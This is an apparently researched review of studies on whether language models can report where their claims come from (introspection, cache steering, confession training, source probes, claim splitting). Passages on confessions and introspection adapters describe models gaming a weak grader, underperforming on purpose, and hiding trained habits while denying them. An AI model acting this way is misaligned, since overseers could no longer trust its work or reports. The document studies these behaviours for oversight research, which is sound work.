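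These results also count against the second explanation. "Paris" fits the model's knowledge equally well before and after the transplant, so a model that only checked its answer against its knowledge would have given the same report both times.

In three of the models, transplanting only the entries for the question changed 75% to 100% of reports, while transplanting only those for the answer changed at most 3%. Changing the larger OLMo model's reports sometimes required transplanting both. In one direction, transplanting the question entries changed 30% of its reports, transplanting the answer entries changed none, and transplanting both changed all of them. Much of the trace therefore seems to form before the model writes any of its answer.

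### Steering the report

A transplant copies a lot of information at once. To find the part that matters, Afendulev and colleagues worked with the two smaller models. They calculated the average difference between the values a model stores after a document that supports the answer and after one that doesn't. They then added this difference to, or subtracted it from, the cache of other conversations, a technique called *steering*. They calculated the difference from some kinds of facts, such as capitals, and tested it on others, such as painters.

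Steering at three times the average difference reversed 98.9% to 100% of reports for every type of document, while random changes of the same size reversed at most 1.1%. In the main tests, the models could still repeat their answers and quote the document word for word, so steering had not simply disrupted their recall of the conversation.

The experimenters also split the cache into the part that lies along these average differences and the rest. Transplanting only the first part changed 97.9% of reports for OLMo and 100% for Qwen, while transplanting only the rest changed 1.1% and 0%. Yet the first part made up only 12% to 36% of the squared difference between the two conversations, depending on the model and on whether they measured keys or values.

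Steering a model while it was still answering also affected which source it used. When the models were told to follow the document, steering them towards memory changed 71% of OLMo's answers and 51% of Qwen's from the document's false answer to the true one. When they were told to distrust the document, steering them towards it changed 85% of OLMo's answers and 73% of Qwen's from the true answer to the false one. Random changes switched at most 4.1% of answers, except in the test of steering OLMo towards the document, where they switched 24%. The trace therefore appears connected to how the model chooses its source.

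### What the trace could record

The trace might record that the document contained an answer, or that the model used it. The difference matters for detecting post-rationalisation. When a model answers from memory and the document also contains the answer, the model would report "context" if the trace records what was available, and "knowledge" if it records what the model used.

Afendulev and colleagues tried to separate the two by keeping the document fixed and changing only the instructions, so that the model followed the document in one conversation and its own knowledge in the other. Steering along the resulting difference also changed many reports. But the answers differed between the conversations too ("Tokyo" in one and "Paris" in the other), so the comparison doesn't fully separate the two, and Afendulev and colleagues leave the question open.

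The trace also contains less private information than the word "trace" suggests. A model computes its cache from the text of the conversation, so the same text produces the same entries, apart from rounding, whether the model wrote the answer or someone typed it in. If a user pasted the whole exchange into a new session, the model should give the same source report about an answer it had never produced. The trace could be the result of a comparison the model made between the document and the question while producing the answer.

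In this setting, then, the model does not compare its answer with the document again when it reports a source, though it may draw on the stored result of an earlier comparison. If the same holds for longer texts, asking a model for its source is a poor way to catch a misreading. A model that misread "metformin" as a recorded diagnosis of diabetes while summarising the notes would probably report the notes as its source, because the report would draw on the state that the misreading produced.

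That goes well beyond what these experiments tested. The conversations were under 300 tokens long, the facts were simple, and the source question had one wording and two permitted answers. A prompt that repeats the record and asks for the supporting passage might well make a model reread it. The MirageBench self-audit, for instance, gives the model the three facts again.

The experiments also don't measure how accurate source reports are. Afendulev and colleagues kept only the conversations in which both the answer and the unedited report were as expected. They kept 92% to 100% of conversations, except with irrelevant facts on the smallest model, where they kept 81% to 82% because the model often refused to answer. The filter makes sense for studying how an edit changes a report, but it removes the incorrect reports that a study of accuracy would have to count.

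### Reality monitoring

People face a similar problem with their memories. Someone may clearly remember locking the front door but be unsure whether they did it or only thought about it. Psychologists call the ability to tell the two apart *reality monitoring*. According to an influential account by Johnson and Raye, people judge by the qualities of the memory, since memories of things they saw or heard have more perceptual detail and memories of things they imagined have more traces of mental effort. An idea that came to mind without effort is therefore easy to mistake for something seen or heard. In experiments with pairs of words, people do better than chance but far from perfectly, and they tend to mistake words they imagined for words they saw. They are as confident when they get the source of an imagined word wrong as when they get it right.

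In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) gave six language models a version of this test, using word pairs from an earlier human study. For half of the pairs, the model received both words and had to copy the second. For the other half, it received only the first and had to come up with the second itself. It then had to say whether the second word came from outside or from itself.

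When this question came straight after each pair, the models recognised their own words every time. Their accuracy on supplied words ranged from 47.9% for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to 100% for Llama 3.3 70B. One common cause of error was that a model wrote a different word instead of copying the supplied one, which makes it hard to say where "the" word came from.

The second experiment added a delay by having the models work through 10 or 20 pairs before saying where the words had come from. Without feedback on their answers, they correctly identified the source of supplied words 76% of the time, but the source of their own words only 38% of the time.

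The models attributed 76% of supplied words to an outside source, but they also attributed 62% of their own words to one. The 76% figure therefore makes them look better than they were, since they mostly gave the same answer regardless of where a word came from. One version of Gemma 3 27B attributed all of its own words to an outside source in 376 of 400 sessions. Ranjan and colleagues used *d′* ("d-prime") to measure how well the models told the two kinds of words apart, discounting any preference for one answer. A *d′* of zero is chance, and 2 corresponds to about 84% correct for a judge with no such preference. Most of the models scored close to zero. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 2.0 in the shorter sessions and 1.6 in the longer ones.

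If "this word is mine" were used as an inference flag, it would have a recall of 38% and a precision of 62%. The precision is that high only because half of the words were the model's own. With the same error rates, it would fall to about 15% in a summary where the model had added only one claim in ten.

This kind of error makes a model's additions look like source content. Suppose an assistant summarises the invented patient's notes and writes that he has type 2 diabetes. Later, the doctor asks which conditions the notes record. If the assistant mistakes its own sentence for part of the notes, it will list diabetes as a recorded condition and may suggest an eye examination for diabetics. The opposite error, mistaking something in the notes for its own inference, would only lead the doctor to check the record unnecessarily. The models in the experiment made the first, more harmful error more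 often.

Telling the models after each answer whether it was right did not solve the problem. Accuracy evened out at about 57% for both kinds of words, but the overall average barely changed. The effects differed by model. Gemma 3 12B began to swap the two labels, so it was wrong more often than it would have been by guessing. Llama 3.3 70B became slightly more accurate in the shorter sessions, but its confidence became misleading, tending to be higher when it was wrong (AUROC 0.34).

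All six models are older open-weight ones, and only four are distinct, since two are variants of the Gemma 3 models in the test. Current models might do much better, and even among the older ones, Llama 3.3 70B could tell the words apart. Ranjan and colleagues also left the limit on how much text each model could take in at the software's default. If some sessions exceeded that limit, the earliest pairs would have been cut off and the models would have had to guess. The test also used single words, which are very different from claims in a summary.

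Afendulev and colleagues asked for the source immediately after a single answer, when the relevant state was recent and there was nothing to confuse it with. An assistant that has exchanged dozens of messages with a user has many similar statements to keep apart. The two studies tested reports about different sources, so their results for immediate and delayed questions can't be compared directly, but good source reports about the last answer are weak evidence of good reports about something from twenty messages ago.

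### Evidence that models can introspect

Researchers disagree about whether language models can *introspect*, meaning observe and report on their own internal processing. If models can, their reports of where an answer came from could include information that isn't available from the conversation. Otherwise, a checker reading the same text could identify the source just as well.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the best-known evidence that models can detect some of their own internal states, from experiments on Anthropic's Claude models. In the method, called *concept injection*, the experimenter records a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) as it processes a prompt about some concept, then subtracts its activations for other prompts. The difference represents the concept. The experimenter adds it to the model's activations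 in another conversation and asks the model whether it notices an injected thought.

With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own words. None of the standard Claude models claimed to notice anything in 100 trials without an injection. The same injections did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions.

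Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to source reporting. The experimenter put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. But when the experimenter also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as intentional. As in the cache transplants, changing the model's earlier internal state changed its answer even though the text was the same.

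*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues including Lindsey, later reported moderate detection rates and no false alarms across a variety of prompts. Detection was strongest when the models took on the assistant role they learn in later training.

Lindsey does not claim this ability is dependable. The models failed in most trials and may have made up many of the details they added about their experience. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models could detect that something unusual had happened even when they could not reliably identify the injected concept, and that they tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". A model could similarly have a real signal that a claim was doubtful and still give a false account of where the claim came from.

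Another kind of evidence comes from asking models to predict their own behaviour. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) introduces Introspect-Bench, a benchmark with four tasks. A model has to predict a particular word of its own reply, predict the choice it would make in an ethical dilemma after reasoning, work out which of five similar questions led to one of its responses, or guess a secret word from clues it wrote in another session. In the prediction tasks, it has to answer without reasoning first, so it can't act out the behaviour and report the result. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021), which suggests that they have some information about themselves that other models lack.

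Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, applied a stricter comparison and found no such advantage. They measured how often models behaved in certain ways, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objected, and asked the models to predict their own rates. Even when a model saw the exact test questions, its predictions correlated with its behaviour at only 0.24. The same model's predictions about "capable AI agents in general" correlated with its own behaviour at 0.28, and the average of other models' predictions about themselves correlated with it at 0.35. The larger models Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 showed no more knowledge specific to themselves. The models also predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

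The two results can both be right. Introspect-Bench mostly tests whether a model can predict its next few words or a single choice, and the model may already have computed part of that when it makes the prediction. Blandfort and Pawar's tests concern how often a model does something across many situations, and no single internal state contains that rate. A model's report on the source of its last answer is closer to the first case, so it deserves more trust than a general assurance that the model sticks to the notes, which is closer to the second.

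### Whether the input alone explains the results

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that a test of introspection must meet two conditions. It must require *privileged access*, so that nobody could pass it using only the text the model received. It must also require the model to represent something about its own states, such as "I produced this answer by guessing", and not merely to use those states, as it does for every task.

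One of the tests they examined closely resembles a source report. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had given models statements that contradicted what the models knew, such as that Rome is the capital of France. They measured how strongly the known answer and the contradicting answer each registered inside the model, and sorted the results into three levels. The models then had to predict these levels from examples, and their partial success seemed to show that they could observe the conflict between context and memory.

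Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the same labels. Its only input was the initial numerical codes for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", before the model had processed them in context, so it had no access to the rest of the prompt or any sign that the prompt contained an error. On the strength of the known answer, it was right 50% of the time compared with 46% for Llama 3 70B, and 57% compared with 48% for Gemma 3 27B. On the strength of the contradicting answer, it did slightly better than Llama and clearly better than Gemma.

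The likely reason is that some names are much more common than others. A model's memory holds more about a famous country than an obscure one, and a document is less likely to change its answers about the famous one. A model could therefore guess that it relied on memory for well-known facts and on the document for obscure ones, without observing anything about how it answered. Such guesses would often be right, but they would be wrong when a user most needs a report, such as when a model gets a well-known fact from an unreliable document.

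Singh and colleagues also repeated the concept-injection test on open models with an added control. In some trials, they left the activations alone and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B detected real injections with few false alarms, as Claude had, but they also labelled many of these prompts as injections. When the models could choose between a manipulated prompt, a manipulated internal state and no manipulation, they could not reliably distinguish the first two. This suggests that they detect something unusual without identifying whether it came from the prompt or their internal state. Singh and colleagues did not test Claude, which only Anthropic can modify in this way, and they don't conclude that models are incapable of introspection.

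A model may need very little self-observation to report an internal state correctly. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed a model's activations at one of nine sentences and asked it which one. The finished 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 base model was right 89.6% of the time under the best conditions. A simple classifier reading the model's activations was right 99.1% of the time, and it had already reached 98.3% early in training, when the model could only guess. A model that learns to report a signal this easy to read hasn't necessarily gained any wider view of its own processing.

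The cache transplants partly support both sides of this debate. They show that source reports depend on the model's internal state and not only on the text in front of it. But anyone who read the original conversations could have given the same reports by checking whether the document contained the answer, so the reports don't demonstrate privileged access. A source report would be more useful than a check of the document only if it were right in cases the text can't settle, such as when the document and the model's knowledge both contain the answer.

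### Claims with more than one origin

All of these experiments assume that an answer has one source, but the claim that the invented patient has type 2 diabetes draws on both the notes and the model's training.

A model's answer often depends on several sources. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) estimates how much a model's own knowledge, the user's statements and a document's statements each affect its chance of answering correctly. Across 54 combinations of models and question sets, the model's own knowledge accounted for an average of 44.3% of the influence. The share was 77.1% for the GPT-4o family and 37.7% for the Llama family. These are averages over many questions, so they don't show where any single answer came from.

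For a single claim, we can ask what would happen if one of the sources were missing. The table shows what we would expect from a model that reasons sensibly.

| Claim | Without the document | Without the model's knowledge of the subject |
|---|---|---|
| He takes metformin 500 mg twice daily (stated in the notes) | Disappears | Remains |
| He has type 2 diabetes (the notes mention only metformin) | Disappears | Disappears |
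| The capital is Paris (the document says so) | Remains | Remains |
| The capital is Paris (the document is about snow) | Remains | Disappears |

The first and last claims each have one source, so the label "document" or "knowledge" fits them. The diabetes claim needs both sources, so either label alone is incomplete. Dividing the credit between the sources doesn't help, just as nobody can say how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width. When a document states that Paris is the capital of France, either source would have been enough, and the right label depends on which one the model used.

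Adding the label "both" would cover the two middle rows but hide the difference between them. The claim about Paris has two independent grounds, while the diabetes claim needs both of its grounds. A model also uses some knowledge from training in almost every claim. For example, restating the dose from a doctor's note that reads "metformin 500 mg bd" requires the knowledge that "bd" means twice a day.

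An inference flag avoids this problem. The notes don't state that the man has diabetes, so "inferred" is the right flag however much the notes and the model's knowledge each contributed. Building inference flags from source reports would therefore be a mistake. The diabetes claim would go unflagged if the model reported the notes as its source. If it reported its own knowledge, the claim would be flagged, but the doctor would not learn that it rests on a prescription.

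It would be more useful to ask the model which passage it relied on and what assumption leads from that passage to the claim. Here the passage is "Takes metformin 500 mg twice daily" and the assumption is "people who take metformin usually have type 2 diabetes". The doctor can find the passage in the notes and can judge from experience whether the assumption holds for this patient. The doctor can do both even if the model has described its own reasoning incorrectly.

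## Training models to report better, and reading the source from their internal activity

A self-report can be wrong even when the model has the information for a correct one. For example, Gemma 3 4B's stated confidence barely distinguished right trivia answers from wrong ones, but a simple classifier that Cacioli trained on the model's activations separated them with an AUROC of about 0.8. Developers can try to train the model to report such information, or they can read it from the activations and ignore the report.

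### Rewarding the report separately from the answer

In reinforcement learning, a model gradually learns to produce outputs that score well. If one score covers both a summary and its inference flags, the model may learn to leave out flags, because a summary full of "inferred" labels looks less impressive.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward honest reporting separately from the answer itself. After the model answers, it is asked for a *confession*, a report on how well its answer followed the instructions. The confession lists each stated or implied instruction, assesses whether the answer met it, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheats and then reports it therefore keeps any reward from cheating and gets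 a further reward for the report.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour, including hallucination. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases, so the share of violations it failed to report depends on how often it broke instructions. If it broke an instruction in 20% of cases, it would have failed to report 22% of its violations (a recall of 78%). At a violation rate of 50%, the recall would be 91%.

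A model could try to fool the judge of its confession as well as the grader of its task. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that telling the truth to the judge is usually easier. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the grader with a fake solution, cheating earns more reward on average. If a lie in the confession would also succeed half the time, the truth earns more as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time. A model that cheated can usually show how it did so, and the judge needs to verify only that specific admission.

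One of their experiments supports this argument. The model had to write sentences with an exact number of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words, which fooled the judge more and more often. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but they became more accurate during training, until the model reported nearly all of its violations.

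The failed confessions are more worrying for inference flags because, according to OpenAI, almost all of them occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. Training could teach a model to say that nobody mentioned the achievements it invented for a letter of recommendation, since it may well have that information. But if a model misreads "metformin" as a recorded diagnosis of diabetes and doesn't notice the mistake, a reward for honesty gives it no new information about the notes.

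Confessions also did less well on questions about what influenced an answer. Barak and colleagues tested whether a monitor could tell that a hint or a bias had affected the model, and in many cases the monitor did worse with the confession than with the model's written reasoning. This was only a first comparison, on tests not designed for confessions. But these tests are closer to source reporting than the ones about broken instructions, because a source report is also about what influenced an answer.

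Training mainly improved recall. When the model had misbehaved, it became more likely to report a failed instruction and less likely to say it was unsure. When it had behaved well, it rarely reported a failure even before training. The exception was a test that gave models a reason to do badly on purpose. The trained model seemed to confess less there, but in most of these cases it admitted giving wrong answers and just did not explicitly say it had done so to avoid a high score.

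### Choosing the training examples

The confession judge needs no answer key, but other methods train a model on examples of correct reports. Whether the training works can depend on the choice of examples, as Cacioli found when trying to improve Gemma 3 4B's verbal confidence.

The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. The target for its stated confidence on each question depended on how many of the ten answers were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli calls this self-consistency, though counting correct answers requires an answer key. The preregistered plan was to train only on questions where the model's most common answer was correct, so that it wouldn't learn false answers.

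This filter removed nearly all the low-confidence examples. Most of the 1,107 remaining questions had a target of 95%, so the model could do well in training by always stating 95%. Its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and its accuracy on new trivia questions fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. The experiment failed under the registered rules.

In an unplanned follow-up, Cacioli removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions. The AUROC rose to 0.774. In a control with the same targets assigned to questions at random, it was 0.501, so the improvement depended on matching the targets to the questions. However, the model stated almost only two confidence values, 95% and 5%. It was right 77.1% of the time when it stated 95% and 22.3% when it stated 5%. Its accuracy fell to 49.7%, so the training had changed its answers as well as its confidence. On multiple-choice questions from a different test,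 the AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. The study covers one small model and one training run, so the improvement needs replication.

A developer could easily repeat the mistake by using ordinary summaries to train a model to flag its inferences. If 95% of the claims in the training set were stated in the record, the model could label every claim "stated" and be right 95% of the time. The training set needs many unstated claims, and some of them must be plausible, like the diabetes claim, or the model may learn to flag only obvious inventions.

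### Training a model to describe its habits

Another method trains a model to describe its general behaviour. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B and trained each to have a known habit, such as downplaying fire risks or adding errors when asked to correct spelling. They then trained a single *adapter*, a small set of extra weights, so that any copy with the adapter would describe its own habit. A further round of training rewarded accurate descriptions over invented ones.

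They tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden habits and were trained to deny them. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its habit. With the adapter, at least one guess was right 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. The adapter had not been trained on these models, and some of them were made by quite different methods, so it had learned more than a fixed set of answers.

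But Shenoy and colleagues found that the adapter also produced many false reports, tending to attribute habits from its training examples to models that didn't have them. When attached to two models that deliberately underperform on tests, it reported this kind of behaviour in 33.0% of responses, compared with 15.8% when attached to models that don't do this. If one model in ten had the habit and the same rates applied, only about 19% of such reports would be true.

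Even a perfect adapter might report that a model tends to add diagnoses to patient summaries, which would be a good reason for a hospital to check the summaries. But it would not show whether the diagnosis in a particular summary came from the notes, which is what an inference flag is meant to show.

The adapters suggest that much of the relevant information is already inside the model. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, a tiny adapter in a single layer achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the training mostly brings out an ability the model already had. If so, researchers may be able to read some information without asking the model for a report.

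### A probe for the source of an answer

A *probe* is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. The simplest version multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into the probability that an answer came from memory. Learning the weights requires examples in which the source is known, which are hard to get because a document often contains facts that the model also learned in training.

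In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) built a dataset called AttriWiki to solve this problem. They took passages from Wikipedia and picked out names of people, places and other things. For each name, they first tested whether the model could produce it without the full passage, using a dialogue, a direct question and the passage cut off just before the name. If the model succeeded even once, they counted the name as known.

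If the model knew a name, they deleted every mention of it from the passage. For example, a passage about *Frankenstein* would lose all mentions of Mary Shelley and end with "The author of the novel Frankenstein is named", so the model would have to complete the sentence from memory. If the model didn't know the name, they left it in and deleted a different name, so the model could only get the answer from the passage. They did this for three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which gave about 24,000 to 27,000 examples per model.

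The best probe reached an F1 score of 0.96 on new examples. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here averaged over the two sources. Some of this could come from the passages' wording, since well-known and obscure things tend to be described differently. Classifiers given only the text scored between 0.65 and 0.68, so wording helps but can't account for the whole result.

The probe also worked on two other sets of questions without further training, with an accuracy of 92% to nearly 100%. In one set, each question came with a paragraph containing the answer, which the model didn't otherwise know. The other set had no paragraphs. A probe that only detected whether there was a paragraph would have been perfectly accurate on both sets, so Brink and colleagues also paired questions the model could answer from memory with unrelated paragraphs. The probe still attributed 92% of these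 answers to memory.

The probes did much worse when the unrelated paragraph contained the words of the answer. On one of the models, a linear probe's accuracy fell to 72% and a more complex probe's to 54%, close to chance. In AttriWiki, the name appears in the passage whenever the document is the source and never when the model answers from memory, so a probe can learn to detect repeated words. Suppose the notes on the invented patient mentioned that his mother had type 2 diabetes, and the model guessed from the metformin that he has it too. Because the words "type 2 diabetes" would be in the notes, the probe might well wrongly attribute the claim about the son to them.

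Results also depended on the subject. When a document contradicted what the model knew, the probe's F1 was between 0.77 and 0.81, better than an earlier probe trained on exactly such conflicts. But it scored only 0.37 to 0.63 on questions about which company owns a product, and AttriWiki contains almost no facts of this kind. Patient notes differ from Wikipedia much more than these questions do. Brink and colleagues add that the probe struggles when an answer has no clear name to focus on, as with "walks unaided".

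### When the document and memory agree

A probe would be most useful when the document and the model's memory contain the same answer, but it is also hardest to test in those cases. When Brink and colleagues asked models questions that could be answered from either source, the probe attributed 87.1% of the answers to the document. The models may have drawn mostly on the document, but nobody has an independent record of which source they used. A similar question remains open for the cache transplants.

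In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) run a model with and without a document and compare its activations, because a document may change the model's internal state differently if the model saw it in training. They take the difference between the two states at the last token, reduce it to one number per layer, and train a classifier on these numbers to predict whether the document was in the training data.

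On passages from Wikipedia, the classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95 across nine versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. Standard methods that use only the probability the model assigns to the text scored between 0.55 and 0.60. The classifier also did well on a set of books, but it did no better than chance on MIMIR, another set of Wikipedia passages.

The classifier may have done well on Wikipedia more by separating older text from newer text than by detecting the models' memory of the passages. The passages labelled as seen came from before March 2017, and those labelled as unseen came from after February 2018. The models date from 2024, so their training data may well have included many of the "unseen" passages. Yu and colleagues matched passages by topic and still got AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.92, but passages on the same topic can come from different years. They attribute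 the failure on MIMIR to a difference in where its two groups of passages came from, which is puzzling because such a difference would normally make the groups easier to tell apart.

Yu and colleagues say that their method, even with correct labels, does not show which source a model used for any particular output. A model can read a fact from a document it also saw in training. They describe the method as a first step, because a document's presence in the training data means the model could have answered from memory, but does not prove that it did.

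The method is also poorly suited to private records. The notes on the invented patient were presumably never in any model's training data, so the classifier should label them unseen even when the model uses its general knowledge of metformin to infer diabetes.

### Removing parts of the document

*Context attribution* methods look for the parts of a document that affected an answer. Most remove passages and measure how much less likely the answer becomes. If removing "Takes metformin 500 mg twice daily" makes the diabetes claim much less likely, that sentence gets a high score.

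Scoring sentences by how much their removal changes the answer works less well when the model can answer without the document. If a document states that Paris is the capital of France, removing that sentence hardly changes the answer, so it gets a low score, as does an irrelevant sentence about snow. A system that kept only high-scoring passages could therefore discard the one passage that supports the answer.

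*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) tested four of these methods. ContextCite removes many random combinations of passages and estimates each passage's effect from the results. AttriBoT approximates the effect of removing one passage at a time, and TracLLM adds a search that makes this practical for long documents. TokenShapley uses the model's internal representations to divide credit among individual tokens.

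The test used 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, each with six passages. Three passages came from texts the experimenters had used to train the model further, and three from texts they had held back. They used each method's scores to label every passage as knowledge already in the model or new information from the context. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The further training also changed which passages the methods ranked highest. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the agreement before and after this training was only 0.34 to 0.56.

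The near-chance result is only limited evidence against the methods. The methods produce scores, and Trinh and colleagues had to add their own rules to turn these into labels. However, they also found that the scores were close to chance at every possible threshold on the two models they plotted. They used extra training to stand in for a model's original training, because nobody outside the companies knows exactly what that contained. Their labels also describe where a passage came from, which may not match how the model used it. A model might read the answer from a passage in its context even though it had seen that passage in training, and the test would count the label "context" as an error.

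Both this test and the one by Yu and colleagues use training data in place of the missing record of what the model did. The four methods did badly by that standard, but this test did not include AttriWiki's probe, so it doesn't show that activations lack the information.

### Using these methods for inference flags

Probes need access to a model's activations. A hospital can get these if it runs an open model on its own computers, but if it uses a commercial model through an ordinary interface, the provider would have to run the probe. Each model needs its own probe. For AttriWiki, adding a model required a few dollars in text-generation fees and about ten hours on one graphics processor. Once trained, a probe adds almost no computation to running the model.

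Even with access to the model's internal activity, a source probe would be no better than a source report for deciding which claims to flag as inferences, because neither shows whether the record states the claim. Suppose the patient's notes ended with the line "Type 2 diabetes, diagnosed 2015", and the model guessed the diagnosis from the metformin without using that line. A perfect probe would show that the model drew on memory, but the claim would need no flag because the notes state it.

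A probe could still help decide which claims to check first. Brink and colleagues found that models made about 30% more errors when they relied on memory for an answer that only the document contained, and up to 70% more when they relied on an irrelevant document for something they knew. A checker with limited time could start with claims that seem to come from memory, but a 30% increase is too small to justify skipping the others.

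A developer can train for the right target by rewarding flags that agree with the record, whatever the model drew on. The judge scoring the flags would then need to know what the record states. It can verify "stated" quickly if the model quotes the passage, but to verify "inferred" it has to search the whole record for a statement the model may have missed. The confession method benefits from admissions being easy to verify, which is mostly not the case in a long patient file. If the judge accepts "inferred" without searching, the model can earn the reward by flagging everything as inferred. Training accurate flags therefore requires a reliable source check to score them.

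## Breaking an output into claims and finding the evidence for each

A source check first pairs each claim in the output with the evidence span that best supports it, then judges each pair. Mistakes in the first step are hard to fix later because the second step can't reject a claim that the first one missed.

Suppose a model's summary of the invented patient's notes contains the sentence "He is a diabetic who lives with his daughter."

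The checker splits this sentence into two claims, "He is a diabetic" and "He lives with his daughter". It replaces "he" with "the patient" so that each claim makes sense on its own. It keeps both claims because they are factual, but it would drop anything that can't be checked against the notes, such as an opinion. Finally, it looks for the passage in the notes that comes closest to supporting each claim.

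| Claim | Closest evidence span |
|---|---|
| The patient is diabetic | "Takes metformin 500 mg twice daily" |
| The patient lives with his daughter | "His daughter drove him to the appointment" |

Neither passage states the claim next to it, which is much easier to see here than in the original sentence.

When a model fills in a form, the checker only has to write each field and its value as a sentence. A smoking field with the value "no" becomes "The patient does not smoke".

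### Making each claim stand alone

Replacing a pronoun is simple when the output mentions one person, but in "The patient came with his brother, and he is diabetic", "he" could mean either man. The checker should settle this from the rest of the output. If it instead consults the notes and picks the man who takes metformin, it has used the record to decide what the output means, which makes the claim look better supported than it should.

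A claim can also be clear on its own and still lack important context. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example of a podcast about electric vehicles on which John Smith spoke in favour of government regulation. The extracted claim "John Smith supports government regulations" is clear, but a checker might find that he opposes regulating AI and call the claim false. They suggest restoring as much context as possible and seeing whether the verdict changes. In a patient's notes, the missing context is often a date, and "the patient took metformin in 2019" needs different evidence from "the patient takes metformin".

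Deciding when to stop splitting is hard. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that a sentence about a plastic bag ban in California and New York could eventually yield the claim "California exists". Similarly, "lives with his daughter" contains the claim that the patient has a daughter, which the notes support. Counting that claim separately would lower the share of unstated claims in the sentence. The same problem affects the comparison of self-reported and judged rates in MirageBench.

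A checker that discards whole sentences because they contain something it can't check, such as advice, can also discard factual claims. For example, "As a diabetic, he should have his eyes examined every year" gives advice but also states a diagnosis.

### How a bad split hides an inference

A single adjective can add a claim to a sentence. In "The diabetic man takes metformin 500 mg twice daily", the medication and dose come from the notes, but the model inferred that the man is diabetic. If the splitter extracts only "The man takes metformin 500 mg twice daily", the diagnosis is never checked. If it leaves the sentence whole, the checker may approve all of it because nearly the same words appear in the notes. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports this second problem as a recurring error, in which claims with several parts passed because the evidence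 supported some of them.

"Because" is just as easy to mishandle. Suppose the summary reads, "His daughter drove him because he can no longer drive." It makes three claims:

- His daughter drove him.
- He can no longer drive.
- His inability to drive is the reason she drove him.

The notes state only the first claim. Splitting the sentence at "because" produces the first two claims but loses the third, and keeping only the main clause loses both inferences. Programs that split sentences by grammatical rules can make this kind of mistake. In one example from *Rule-Based Approaches to Atomic Sentence Extraction* (2026), the program reduced "During his twenty-year stay in the USA, he played on Broadway" to "He played on Broadway". In another, the sentence said that the building where Marks & Co. was located still exists, but the program kept only the claim about the company's location.

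Splitting can also drop an output's hedges and inference flags. If a summary describes the patient as "probably diabetic" and the splitter writes "The patient is diabetic", the checker will fault the summary for certainty that the splitter added. The splitter therefore has to copy each hedge or flag to every claim it covers. If a sentence contains two claims and one flag, the splitter also has to work out which claim the flag applies to.

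The splitter can also add claims that the output doesn't contain. *MedRAGChecker* (2026), a system for checking biomedical answers, uses a small model to split answers into claims. A manual inspection of 50 sets of claims found invented claims in three. In one case, an answer about high blood pressure mentioned a class of drugs called ACE inhibitors, and the splitter added that doctors prefer them to another class for diabetic patients. The checker correctly marked such claims as unsupported, but they then counted against answers that didn't contain them. Comparing each extracted claim with the original output before checking it against the record would avoid this.

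### Splitting methods and their error rates

The usual starting point is *FActScore* (2023), which splits a text into *atomic facts*, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checks them against a chosen source such as Wikipedia. The score is the share of atomic facts that the source supports, so a text with 30 supported facts out of 40 scores 0.75.

FActScore treats every extracted statement as checkable. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) argues that this makes FActScore unsuitable for most kinds of text, which mix factual claims with advice and opinion. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, each describing one event or state with any details of time, place or identity needed to know what it refers to. *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster version, quotes the full definition, which says a claim should be verifiable against reliable external sources. For a source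 check, that source has to be the record, because an encyclopedia could not confirm that the patient walks with a cane.

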